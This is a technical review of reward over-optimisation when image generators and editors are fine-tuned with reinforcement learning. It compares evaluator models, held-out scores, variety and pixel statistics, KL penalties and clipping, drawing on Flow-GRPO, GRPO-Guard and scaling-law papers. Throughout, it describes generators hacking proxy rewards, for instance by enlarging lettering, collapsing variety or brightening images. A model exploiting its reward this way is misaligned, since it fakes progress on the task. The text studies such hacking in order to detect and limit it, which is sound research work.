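$$r^w_j=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{s^w_j>s^l_k\}$$

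Suppose an evaluator assesses each edit four times, scoring the preferred edit 8, 7, 7 and 4 and the rejected edit 6, 5, 5 and 3. The 8 and both 7s beat all four of the rejected edit's scores and earn a reward of 1, while the 4 beats only the 3 and earns 0.25. Training then makes the reasoning that led to the 4 less likely. Assessments of the rejected edit are rewarded in the same way for scoring below those of the preferred edit. The method can therefore use simple "A is better than B" choices to improve an evaluator that scores one edit at a time. Accuracy on EditReward-Bench rose from 73.3% to 78.2%.

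Guo and colleagues then trained FLUX.Kontext, an open editor, with Flow-GRPO and a KL penalty. In the table, "refined" means the evaluator had been through the stage with human comparisons. The accuracy figures come from the developers' internal test.

| Evaluator used as reward | Accuracy | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 6.27 | 7.25 | 5.77 |
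| Seed-1.5-VL | 79.3% | 6.74 | 6.44 | 6.03 |
| 3B, not refined | 69.3% | 6.52 | 6.26 | 5.63 |
| 3B, refined | 72.0% | 6.67 | 7.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, not refined | 75.4% | 6.81 | 7.25 | 6.20 |
| 7B, refined | 82.2% | 6.86 | 7.20 | 6.24 |

The editor over-optimised against the unrefined 3-billion-parameter evaluator. This evaluator gave higher rewards during training than its refined version, but the trained editor scored below the untrained model because perceptual quality had dropped by a whole point. Seed-1.5-VL judged pairs correctly far more often, yet training with it reduced quality similarly, so pairwise accuracy again did not fully predict how well an evaluator would work in training. Seed-1.5-VL may make more of its errors on visual quality, which a single accuracy figure cannot show.

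Qwen-Image-Edit was already a strong editor, and training it with the refined evaluator raised its overall score only from 7.45 to 7.50. Its score for changing a person's movement or pose rose from 4.01 to 4.62, while its scores in several other categories fell slightly.

### Which model judges the result

A gain on GEdit-Bench is more convincing when the judge differs from the evaluator used in training. Guo and colleagues report that the benchmark's original protocol uses GPT-4.1. The table lists each training evaluator with its judge.

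| Training evaluator | What it learned from | Editor | GEdit overall | Judge | Human comparison of the trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM-Edit-8B | VLM-generated marks | Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 7.54 to 7.84 | Not named | None |
| EditScore-7B | GPT-4.1's marks | OmniGen2 | 6.28 to 6.68 | GPT-4.1 by the standard protocol | None |
| JRM | Human choices, GPT-5's explanations | OmniGen2 | 6.42 to 7.42 | Not named | None |
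| Edit-R1 verifier, 7B | Seed-1.5-VL's reasoning, human choices | FLUX.Kontext | 5.77 to 6.24 | GPT-4.1 | Preferred to the original |

EditScore is the evaluator most similar to the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1. It was trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's scores for semantic consistency and perceptual quality, the same two properties GPT-4.1 scores in the benchmark. If GPT-4.1 overrates some kind of edit, EditScore probably does too, and the benchmark would count the resulting error as an improvement. Training with EditScore-7B raised the benchmark score by 0.40, compared with 0.45 for training directly on GPT-4.1, which shows how closely EditScore imitates it.

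Luo and colleagues used GPT-5 as a second judge when comparing evaluators for training, and the editor trained on GPT-4.1's scores again came out ahead (5.834 against 5.768). They give no GPT-5 score for the untrained editor, so this check supports the choice of evaluator but doesn't show how much of the gain from training would appear in GPT-5's scores. JRM's gains on OmniGen2 give the general approach some independent support, since JRM's ranking came from people. If GPT-4.1 was also the judge there, as the standard protocol implies, the training evaluator and the judge overlap less, although GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 model that wrote JRM's explanations come from the same company and may share some preferences.

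Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. Before training, OmniGen2 scored 6.28 in Luo and colleagues' experiments and 6.42 in Yang and colleagues', a difference as large as the entire gain Luo and colleagues measured with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. FLUX.Kontext's score before training ranges from 5.77 to 6.31 across the four papers. It is better to compare evaluators by how much each improved an editor over the same team's score for that editor before training, although a weak editor has more room to improve than a strong one.

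Only Guo and colleagues report how people judged a trained editor. FLUX.Kontext trained with their 7-billion-parameter evaluator got a good–same–bad score of +23.2 against the original. This score is normally the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, so if 30% were ties, people preferred the trained editor in about 47% of comparisons and the original in about 23%. The result agrees with the rise in GEdit-Bench's overall score, and the evaluator used in training has little direct connection to the benchmark's judge. There is no such human comparison for JRM's OmniGen2, which has the largest automatic gain of the four.

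## Automatic measurements that show whether a gain is real

Nearly every working training run raises the proxy score, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the images improved. A developer also needs measurements that training doesn't optimise, taken at every checkpoint with the same prompts and seeds.

| Measurement | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | Average on prompts set aside for validation | It keeps rising after the other measurements stop improving |
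| Held-out scores | At least two evaluators that differ from the proxy in design and training data | Any of them falls, or all of them level off while the proxy climbs |
| Variety | Distances between images from different seeds for one prompt | It drops below the starting model's value |
| Image statistics | Brightness, saturation and similar averages | Steady drift in one direction |
| Unfamiliar prompts | Held-out scores and untrained skills on prompts unlike the training prompts | They get worse while results on training-style prompts improve |

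Before training, the developer should fix the prompts, seeds, exact version of each evaluator, and the size of change that would count as damage. The test images should come from the sampler users will get, because the noisy training sampler adds grain and extra variation.

Reusing prompts and seeds also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a score varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the developer compares two checkpoints on 500 prompts. If the two checkpoints' scores are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05. If scores for images from the same prompt and seed correlate at 0.75, the standard error falls to about 0.025. Without the pairing, the developer would need four times as many prompts for the same precision.

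### The curve of proxy against held-out score

The simplest diagnostic is to plot each checkpoint's held-out score against its proxy score. Both scores usually rise while training makes real improvements. Later, the held-out score may level off and then fall as the proxy score keeps rising. This fall can come later than the change in human opinion. In the *GDRO* text-rendering run, people already preferred the untrained model's images before UnifiedReward's alignment score had fallen. Two training methods can have very different speeds, so a fair comparison uses their held-out scores at the same proxy score, not after the same number of steps.

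Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a formula to curves of this kind for language models. A fixed reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the labels for training the proxies. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the fixed model's score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

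Here $d$ measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum. Writing $d=x\,d^*$ gives a curve with the same shape for any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

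$$\frac{R(x\,d^*)}{R(d^*)}=x\,(1-\log x)$$

If the formula holds, stopping somewhat early loses less of the gain than stopping late by the same factor. A run that stops at half the best distance keeps 85% of the possible gain, while one that goes to twice the best distance keeps 61%. At $e\approx2.7$ times the best distance, no gain is left. Since KL divergence is the square of $d$, these distances correspond to a quarter, four times and about 7.4 times the best KL divergence.

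The early part of a run is a poor predictor of where the peak will be. With $\alpha=1$, the predicted gains at $d=3$ are 2.18 for $\beta=0.25$ and 2.01 for $\beta=0.30$, a difference that noise could easily hide. But the peaks are at $d=20.1$ and $d=10.3$, or KL divergences of about 403 and 106. A developer can use the formula to describe a curve that has already peaked, but should not rely on it to predict the peak.

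The constants for language models also don't carry over to image generators. For a denoising model, the KL divergence that is easy to compute covers the whole sequence of noisy images. It is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images, since different sequences can end in the same image. The sequence divergence also depends on the sampler. Under Flow-GRPO's noise formula, the same change in the predicted velocity gives a KL divergence 3.8 times as large at $a=0.3$ as at $a=0.7$. A fit for an image generator would therefore need its own constants for each evaluator and sampler.

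### How the evaluator's training data limits the gain

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to Gao and colleagues' set-up and asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data behind the proxy. Their theoretical model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain obeys

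$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average.

Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, extra data raises it much only in large amounts. If $p=0.01$, then 100,000 comparisons limit the gain to $3.9\sigma$, and a million limit it to $4.45\sigma$, only 14% more. The KL divergence at which the data becomes the tighter limit rises from 7.6 to 9.9. The bound describes the best that any policy could do, so it can't be used to predict how steeply the true score falls when a policy exploits a particular proxy.

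Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of text responses, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different numbers of pairs, $M$. They measured the largest true gain from picking the response that the proxy scored highest among up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation between models, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments give strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

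Tests that select or reweight existing samples also cover a narrow range of optimisation. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. After a long reinforcement-learning run, an image generator can produce pictures that the starting model would almost never make, so selecting from the starting model's samples does not test the proxy on those pictures.

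### A composite held-out score

A single held-out evaluator can be wrong, so some researchers average several. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a change to clipping, divides each of three held-out scores by the starting model's score and takes the mean. The table shows the paper's baseline runs, which trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ordinary Flow-GRPO and no KL penalty.

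| Training reward | Proxy score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| GenEval, 1,860 steps | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Text accuracy, 480 steps | 0.58 to 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| PickScore, 1,020 steps | 21.5 to 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |

For the GenEval run, the calculation is

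$$\frac13\left(\frac{0.236}{0.293}+\frac{0.85}{1.06}+\frac{3.05}{3.31}\right)=\frac{0.805+0.802+0.921}{3}\approx0.84$$

The composite correctly indicates damage after training on GenEval and on text accuracy, but not after training on PickScore. The PickScore run has the highest composite of the three, 16% above the starting model's, yet Wang and colleagues show that its generator drew nearly identical faces from different seeds and distorted body proportions.

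The prompts may have contributed to the high figure. Wang and colleagues measured all three held-out scores on PickScore's validation prompts. These are unfamiliar to a generator trained on GenEval's short object descriptions, but the PickScore run trained on the same kind of prompt.

The averaging method also relies on ratios of Bradley–Terry scores, which are arbitrary because only differences between the scores are meaningful. If every ImageReward score were 1 higher, the composite would rise from 0.84 to 0.87 for the GenEval run and fall from 1.16 to 1.11 for the PickScore run. ImageReward has extra weight here only because its average happens to be near 1.

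In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) subtract the starting model's average score from the trained model's and divide by the standard deviation of the starting model's scores. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number does not change the result. Averaging these results across different kinds of score can still hide a sharp fall in one behind a rise in another, so the developer should also report each result separately.

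### Why similar evaluators miss the same faults

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all trained on people's choices between generated images. If annotators tended to choose vivid images, or rarely saw a certain kind of distortion, all three can make the same error. PickScore and HPSv2 also share CLIP's architecture.

A held-out evaluator can overstate a gain if its errors correlate with the proxy's, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each score is true quality plus an error, and that quality and both errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with quality independent of the errors. Among images with a proxy score 2 points above average, true quality is on average 1 point above average, and the other point is error. If the two evaluators' errors are independent, the held-out score is also 1 point above average, which matches the real gain. If the errors correlate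 at 0.8, the held-out score is 1.8 points above average and overstates the real gain by 80%.

In Liu and colleagues' PickScore run without a KL penalty, held-out quality scores rose while variety collapsed. The generator trained with the penalty kept its variety but scored almost the same, with 1.28 on ImageReward compared with 1.24 without the penalty, and 4.22 on DeQA compared with 4.16. Nobody could have told from these scores which generator had collapsed.

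The overlap between evaluators that Liu and colleagues suspected may explain the stable quality scores. The evaluators missed the loss of variety because they score one image at a time, so they can't detect that two images are the same. In Wang and colleagues' PickScore run, even the object-detector and text-reader scores rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.58 to 0.64, although neither evaluator resembles PickScore. An evaluator with independent errors might have detected the distorted bodies, but detecting the repeated faces required comparing images.

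Before training, a developer can check how much each candidate evaluator overlaps with the proxy by scoring several images per prompt from the starting model with both, then measuring how strongly the scores correlate within each prompt. A low correlation is useful only if the candidate also agrees with people, because random scores would also correlate weakly with the proxy. The developer can then add evaluators for likely faults, such as a VLM that answers questions about anatomy.

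### Variety across seeds

To measure variety, He and colleagues convert each image into a vector $e_i$ with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and average the cosine distance over all pairs in a group of $G$ images from one prompt:

$$\text{Div}=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}\right)$$

Identical images have a distance of 0. The published values appear to be multiplied by 100. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the distance fell from 21.84 to 15.6 after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval without a KL penalty. HPSv3 also fell, from 9.70 to 6.73. CLIPScore, which measures only how well an image matches its text, rose from 28.2 to 28.4 and so did not reveal these declines.

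The average distance over pairs can miss some kinds of collapse. Suppose 24 seeds produce only two distinct pictures, 12 copies of each, and the two pictures are 0.4 apart. Of the 276 pairs, 144 combine different pictures, so the average distance is $0.4\times144/276\approx0.21$, close to the untrained model's value. The distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the group would be 0, which would reveal the repetition. He and colleagues use that nearest-neighbour distance to adjust their training signal, and logging it takes no extra work once the vectors exist.

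Comparing whole-image vectors can also miss repetition in one part of a picture. If the same face appears against 24 different backgrounds, the vectors may still be far apart. For prompts about people, a developer could crop the faces and compare those separately.

Variety can fall because the model has improved. If the starting model draws three, four or five giraffes when the prompt asks for four, training that corrects the count removes unwanted variation. Comparing the variety of only the correct images before and after training distinguishes this from real collapse. Higher variety can also mislead, because random artefacts make images differ more.

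A developer with a suitable collection of real photographs can also measure coverage, the share of real images that have a generated image close to them in feature space. Beltran-Velez and colleagues measured it on 50,000 generated images per model. Their reward came from a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, and they varied the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. Held-out preference scores mostly kept rising up to a weight of 20. But the generated images matched the real ones best at weights between 5 and 10, and coverage had fallen by the time the weight reached 20.

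### Five image statistics

Over-optimisation sometimes changes simple pixel properties that a program can measure without a neural network. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tracked five such properties, each calculated from red, green and blue values ($R$, $G$, $B$) between 0 and 1 and then averaged over all images.

| Statistic | Calculation for one image |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean over pixels of $Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$ |
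| Saturation | Mean over pixels of (largest channel − smallest channel) / largest channel |
| Contrast | Standard deviation of $Y$ across pixels |
| Colourfulness | $\sqrt{\sigma_{rg}^2+\sigma_{yb}^2}+0.3\sqrt{\mu_{rg}^2+\mu_{yb}^2}$ |
| Whiteness | Mean over pixels of the smallest channel |

In the colourfulness formula, $rg=R-G$ and $yb=\tfrac12(R+G)-B$, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations across the image.

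Brightness, saturation and whiteness together indicate the kind of drift. An orange pixel with values (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has a brightness of 0.50, a saturation of 0.75 and a whiteness of 0.20. Mixing it half and half with white gives (0.9, 0.7, 0.6), which raises brightness to 0.75 and whiteness to 0.60 but lowers saturation to 0.33. A washed-out image therefore has high brightness and whiteness but low saturation, whereas lurid colour raises saturation and usually lowers whiteness.

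Beltran-Velez and colleagues used four generators trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These generators make images from class labels such as "scorpion" instead of free text. The researchers then trained them further on ImageReward at three strengths, with a method that uses the evaluator's gradient. At each checkpoint they generated 3,000 images, three per class, with the same seeds throughout, and compared the statistics with those of 3,000 real photographs.

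Weak training did not fix malformed faces and vehicles. Stronger training corrected some of them but made the images noticeably brighter and whiter. Training first on the reward that distinguishes real images from generated ones reduced this drift and gave higher HPSv2 scores at comparable drift.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues also tested what happens when the effect of preference training is exaggerated. At each sampling step, they took the velocity from before preference training and added more than the full change that training had made to it. This generally gave the highest preference scores and the worst image fidelity. For one generator, the maximum average brightness rose from about 0.6 with ordinary guidance to about 0.7. The held-out evaluators, like the proxy, gave the overexposed pictures higher scores, so the pixel statistics revealed a fault that the evaluators missed. A developer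 could use the same exaggeration early in a run to see the direction of drift before it appears in ordinary samples.

These results show that the statistics can reveal drift while preference scores rise, but they come from reward-gradient training and class labels, so they don't establish that Flow-GRPO makes images brighter. For a text-to-image run, the natural reference is the starting model's output on the same prompts, because night scenes should be darker than beach scenes. Drift may be an improvement if the starting model's images were too dull, so a large change is a reason to look at the images before deciding to stop.

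Shuffling an image's pixels doesn't change any of the five statistics, so they can't detect distorted bodies, misplaced objects or stripes. Wang and colleagues found stripes in images from DanceGRPO, whose composite score was still 0.96 after training on text accuracy. Detecting stripes requires a measure that depends on pixel position, such as the strength of repeating patterns along rows and columns. When the reward comes from a text-recognition model, the share of the image covered by lettering is also useful to track, because Wang and colleagues saw it grow steadily as Flow-GRPO over-optimised.

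### Prompts unlike the training prompts

A generator can raise its score on familiar prompts without learning a skill that transfers. Liu and colleagues tested for this after training on GenEval with a KL penalty. They had removed test prompts from the training set, including versions with the two objects reversed, so that training on "a photo of A and B" could not prepare the generator for "a photo of B and A". The table shows the transfer results mentioned earlier and further scores for individual skills. T2I-CompBench++ is the separate benchmark with different objects and relations.

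| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New object classes, overall | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| New object classes, position only | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| T2I-CompBench++, two-dimensional position | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| T2I-CompBench++, three-dimensional position | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| T2I-CompBench++, number of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 |
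| T2I-CompBench++, non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

Position improved most, including for objects that the generator had not been trained to place, while skills that the reward did not cover, such as non-spatial relations and texture, hardly changed. This is good evidence of real learning, because memorising the training prompts would not produce this pattern.

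However, the tests with new classes and larger numbers still use GenEval's detector. If the generator had learned to draw clean silhouettes that the detector recognises easily, this could raise its scores on new objects too. A developer therefore needs new prompts to test whether a skill transfers, and new evaluators to test whether the score reflects more than what the proxy rewards.

A generator can gain a real skill while its pictures get worse. He and colleagues trained a generator without a KL penalty to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on larger numbers. Accuracy rose from 0.01 to 0.28 for ten objects and from 0.01 to 0.15 for eleven, so it had learned some counting ability that extended beyond its training examples. Yet HPSv3 and variety fell sharply in their GenEval run, which also had no penalty. Success on new counting prompts would not have revealed that damage, so the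 unfamiliar prompts should include ordinary requests as well as harder versions of the trained task.

### Choosing a checkpoint from the log

The measurements often disagree about when to stop. Take the firm that trains a generator to put names on boats, with a text reader as the reward and a VLM as the held-out evaluator. Its log might contain these invented results:

| Step | Text score | VLM score | Variety | Area covered by lettering | GenEval |
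|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 3.30 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 3.36 | 0.21 | 8% | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.93 | 3.35 | 0.17 | 15% | 0.60 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 3.20 | 0.14 | 31% | 0.54 |

By step 400, variety has fallen by nearly a quarter since the start, the lettering covers two and a half times as much of the image, and GenEval has begun to drop. The first two scores alone would still favour step 400, because the text score is much higher than at step 200 and the VLM score is almost the same. If the firm had decided in advance to accept at most a 10% loss of variety and a doubling of the lettering's area, it would choose step 200. If it set the limits afterwards, it would be tempted to excuse the damage for the sake of the higher text score.

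Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score also biases that score upward. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 1.9 standard errors on average. The firm should measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts, with at least one evaluator that was not used to choose it. Wang and colleagues similarly monitored training with PickScore in their GenEval and text-accuracy runs and built the final composite from other evaluators.

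## Limiting how far training moves the generator

Choosing an earlier checkpoint addresses over-optimisation after it has happened. Developers can also restrain the generator during training, so that it stays closer to the kinds of image that the evaluator scores reliably. The KL penalty penalises the generator for moving away from the reference model, and GARDO applies this penalty only to images whose scores look suspicious. Clipping and its replacements limit the size of each update.

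### What a KL penalty does to a hackable reward

Suppose training could find the exact generator that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. He and colleagues give the standard solution, in which $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference model's probability of producing image $x$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

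The solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the proxy score. When $\beta$ is large, the factors are nearly equal and the probabilities change little, but a small $\beta$ shifts most of the probability to the highest-scoring images.

In the earlier boat example, the text reader gave scores of 0.6 to misspelt names, 0.9 to correct ones and 1.0 to enormous letters across a smeared hull, while the true values were 0.7, 1.0 and 0.2. Applying the formula to the generator's starting probabilities gives these results:

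| $\beta$ | Misspelt | Correct | Enormous letters | Average text score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 39% | 47% | 14% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 59% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 40% | 59% | 0.96 | 0.52 |

At $\beta=0.25$, the average text score and the average true value are both higher than before training. At $\beta=0.10$, the text score is higher still, but the true value is below where it started. Before training, the generator made one picture with enormous letters for every five correct ones. The formula multiplies this ratio of enormous-letter pictures to correct ones by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is 1.5 at $\beta=0.25$ and 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$. A stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) brings the multiplier closer to 1 but never below it.

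These values of $\beta$ are not comparable with Flow-GRPO's, because Flow-GRPO averages the divergence over denoising steps and divides the rewards by their spread.

### An uneven charge across denoising steps

The divergence between two generators' finished images is infeasible to compute, so Flow-GRPO charges for the divergence at each denoising step. Each step is a Gaussian with the same variance under both models, which gives Liu and colleagues a closed form:

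$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{2s_t^2}\,\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2,\qquad s_t=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

They also express it through the two models' velocities, but their noise schedule, $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, allows a further simplification that they do not make. Under this schedule, the two means differ by $(1+a^2/2)\,\Delta t$ times the difference in velocity at every step, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac a2+\frac1a\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

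The fraction $(1-t)/t$ is 9 at $t=0.1$ and 1/9 at $t=0.9$, so the penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large near the end of generation as near the start. The change moves the predicted mean by the same distance at both steps, but the sampler adds nine times as much noise at $t=0.9$, and the penalty is proportional to the square of the distance divided by the noise.

This leaves the early steps, which set the layout, least restrained. If a small shift in the mean raised the expected advantage at the same rate at both steps, the reward and the penalty would balance at a shift 81 times as large at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.1$. The rate differs between steps in practice, so 81 is not an estimate of how much further the early steps drift. But the penalty does comparatively little to prevent early changes that empty the background or enlarge the main object.

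Ping and colleagues keep a heavier weight on late steps for the Flow-CPS sampler because, they argue, small velocity changes affect the output most at those steps. Their argument seems more convincing for fine texture than for layout.

The imbalance comes from the noise schedule. With DanceGRPO's constant noise level of 0.3, the penalty for the same velocity change would be only about twice as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. A developer who wants to keep Flow-GRPO's schedule could multiply the penalty by $t/(1-t)$ to penalise velocity changes equally at every step, but this would need testing.

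The formula also shows why a developer should retune $\beta$ after changing the sampler. Each step's divergence is proportional to $\Delta t$, and the objective averages over steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the penalty. Lowering the noise level $a$ increases the penalty.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. In the table, accuracy comes from each task's own test prompts, and the other scores come from DrawBench, a varied set of general prompts.

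| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Task accuracy | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |

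The penalty reduced final accuracy by at most 0.01 and prevented nearly all of the fall in DeQA. In both penalised runs, the final ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores were higher than the untrained model's, although the aesthetic score was slightly lower. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

The penalty's main drawback was that runs took longer to reach the same reward. He and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of steps, which gives an idea of the delay. Their penalised runs used $\beta=0.01$ with Flow-GRPO and 0.04 with DiffusionNFT.

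| Algorithm and reward | Steps | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, text | 600 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval | 400 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval | 1,200 | – | 0.90 |

With DiffusionNFT, the penalised run scored lower even after three times as many steps than the unpenalised run had after 400. Each step of the paper's own Flow-GRPO-based method took about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, so 2,000 steps take about 27 hours and 6,000 would take more than three days.

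The delay also depends on how the algorithm normalises rewards. The Flow-GRPO runs in this table did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation were 0.1, the undivided advantages would be ten times smaller, so a $\beta$ of 0.01 would restrain the generator as strongly as a $\beta$ of 0.1 does with the division. This may be why the penalty slowed these runs so much, even though $\beta$ was only a quarter of Liu and colleagues' value.

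### Whether the penalty is just a slower way to stop early

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the held-out measurements decline. It needs no change to the algorithm, only regular measurements and saved weights. But it applies one stopping point to every prompt, and different prompts may need different ones. For example, a generator may already be over-optimised on shop signs, enlarging their letters, while it still needs more training to spell the names on boats correctly.

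In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, a KL penalty affected the fixed model's score much as stopping early did. Liu and colleagues claim that the two are not equivalent for image generators, because their penalised run reached the same high reward as the unpenalised run without its loss of quality. Their final scores support this claim but do not prove it, because the unpenalised run may have first reached 0.95 on GenEval with better images, then lost quality while its score stayed level.

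A fairer test compares the two runs when each first reaches a given proxy score. If the penalised run follows the same curve of held-out score against proxy score, only more slowly, early stopping would have worked as well as the penalty. If its held-out scores are higher at the same proxy score, the penalty has changed what the generator learned. In the penalised GenEval run, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03. Early stopping could have matched this only if the unpenalised run's ImageReward was also well above its starting value when accuracy reached 0.95, and then fell by more than half.

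Developers who use the penalty still need to decide when to stop training. In He and colleagues' penalised DiffusionNFT run, GenEval rose from 0.72 to 0.90 between steps 400 and 1,200. Over the same steps, ImageReward fell from 1.14 to 0.89, PickScore from 22.54 to 21.96 and HPSv3 from 11.51 to 10.04. Which checkpoint is better depends on how much the developer values the extra accuracy.

### Why clipping restrains some updates and misses others

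Clipping should limit both increases and decreases in a step's probability. Wang and colleagues, who developed GRPO-Guard, recorded how often each limit took effect in Flow-GRPO. Many importance ratios fell below the lower limit at the final denoising step, but none exceeded the upper limit at any step, so clipping did not limit the updates that made high-scoring images more probable.

Their explanation starts from the Gaussian step. Let $d=\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the shift in the predicted mean since the start of the round, $s$ the standard deviation of the step's noise, and $z$ the standard normal noise that the sampler drew. The sampled point is $\mu_{\text{old}}+sz$, so

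$$\log\rho=\frac{\|sz\|^2-\|sz-d\|^2}{2s^2}=\frac{z\cdot d}{s}-\frac{\|d\|^2}{2s^2}$$

The first term averages zero. The second is always negative and equals $-D$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the old and new steps, so the average log ratio is also $-D$. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ratios are too low for high-scoring images to reach the upper limit, and they describe this negative bias as a key distinction from language models.

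However, the average log ratio under the old policy is minus the KL divergence for any pair of distributions, including a language model's word probabilities. A negative average log ratio also doesn't mean that the ratio itself averages less than 1. Under the old policy,

$$\mathbb E[\rho]=\int p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,dx=\int p_\theta(x)\,dx=1$$

The average ratio is also 1 in the Gaussian case, where the log ratio has mean $-D$ and variance $2D$, giving $e^{-D+D}=1$. More than half of the ratios are below 1, but a smaller number of large ones balance them. The average below 1 that Wang and colleagues observed must have another cause.

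A likely cause is a mean where the probability formula has a sum. At 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium represents a noisy image as $n=65{,}536$ numbers, and the log-probability of a step is a sum over all of them. If the program averages over them instead, every log ratio shrinks by a factor of $n$. Its mean becomes $-D/n$ and its variance $2D/n^2$, so the average ratio is

$$\mathbb E[\bar\rho]=\exp\!\left(-\frac Dn+\frac D{n^2}\right)<1$$

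The published numbers fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues report ratios that typically lie within 0.001 of 1. If these were true importance ratios with a standard deviation of 0.001, $D$, and so the shift in the mean, would be 0.0000005, too small to see beside the spread. With averaging, a $D$ of 6.6 shifts the mean by 0.0001 and gives a standard deviation of 0.000055, so the shift is easy to see. Averaging would also explain why their baseline uses a clipping range as narrow as 0.0001. Anyone can settle the matter by checking whether the log-probability function in the public code takes a sum or a mean over the image's dimensions.

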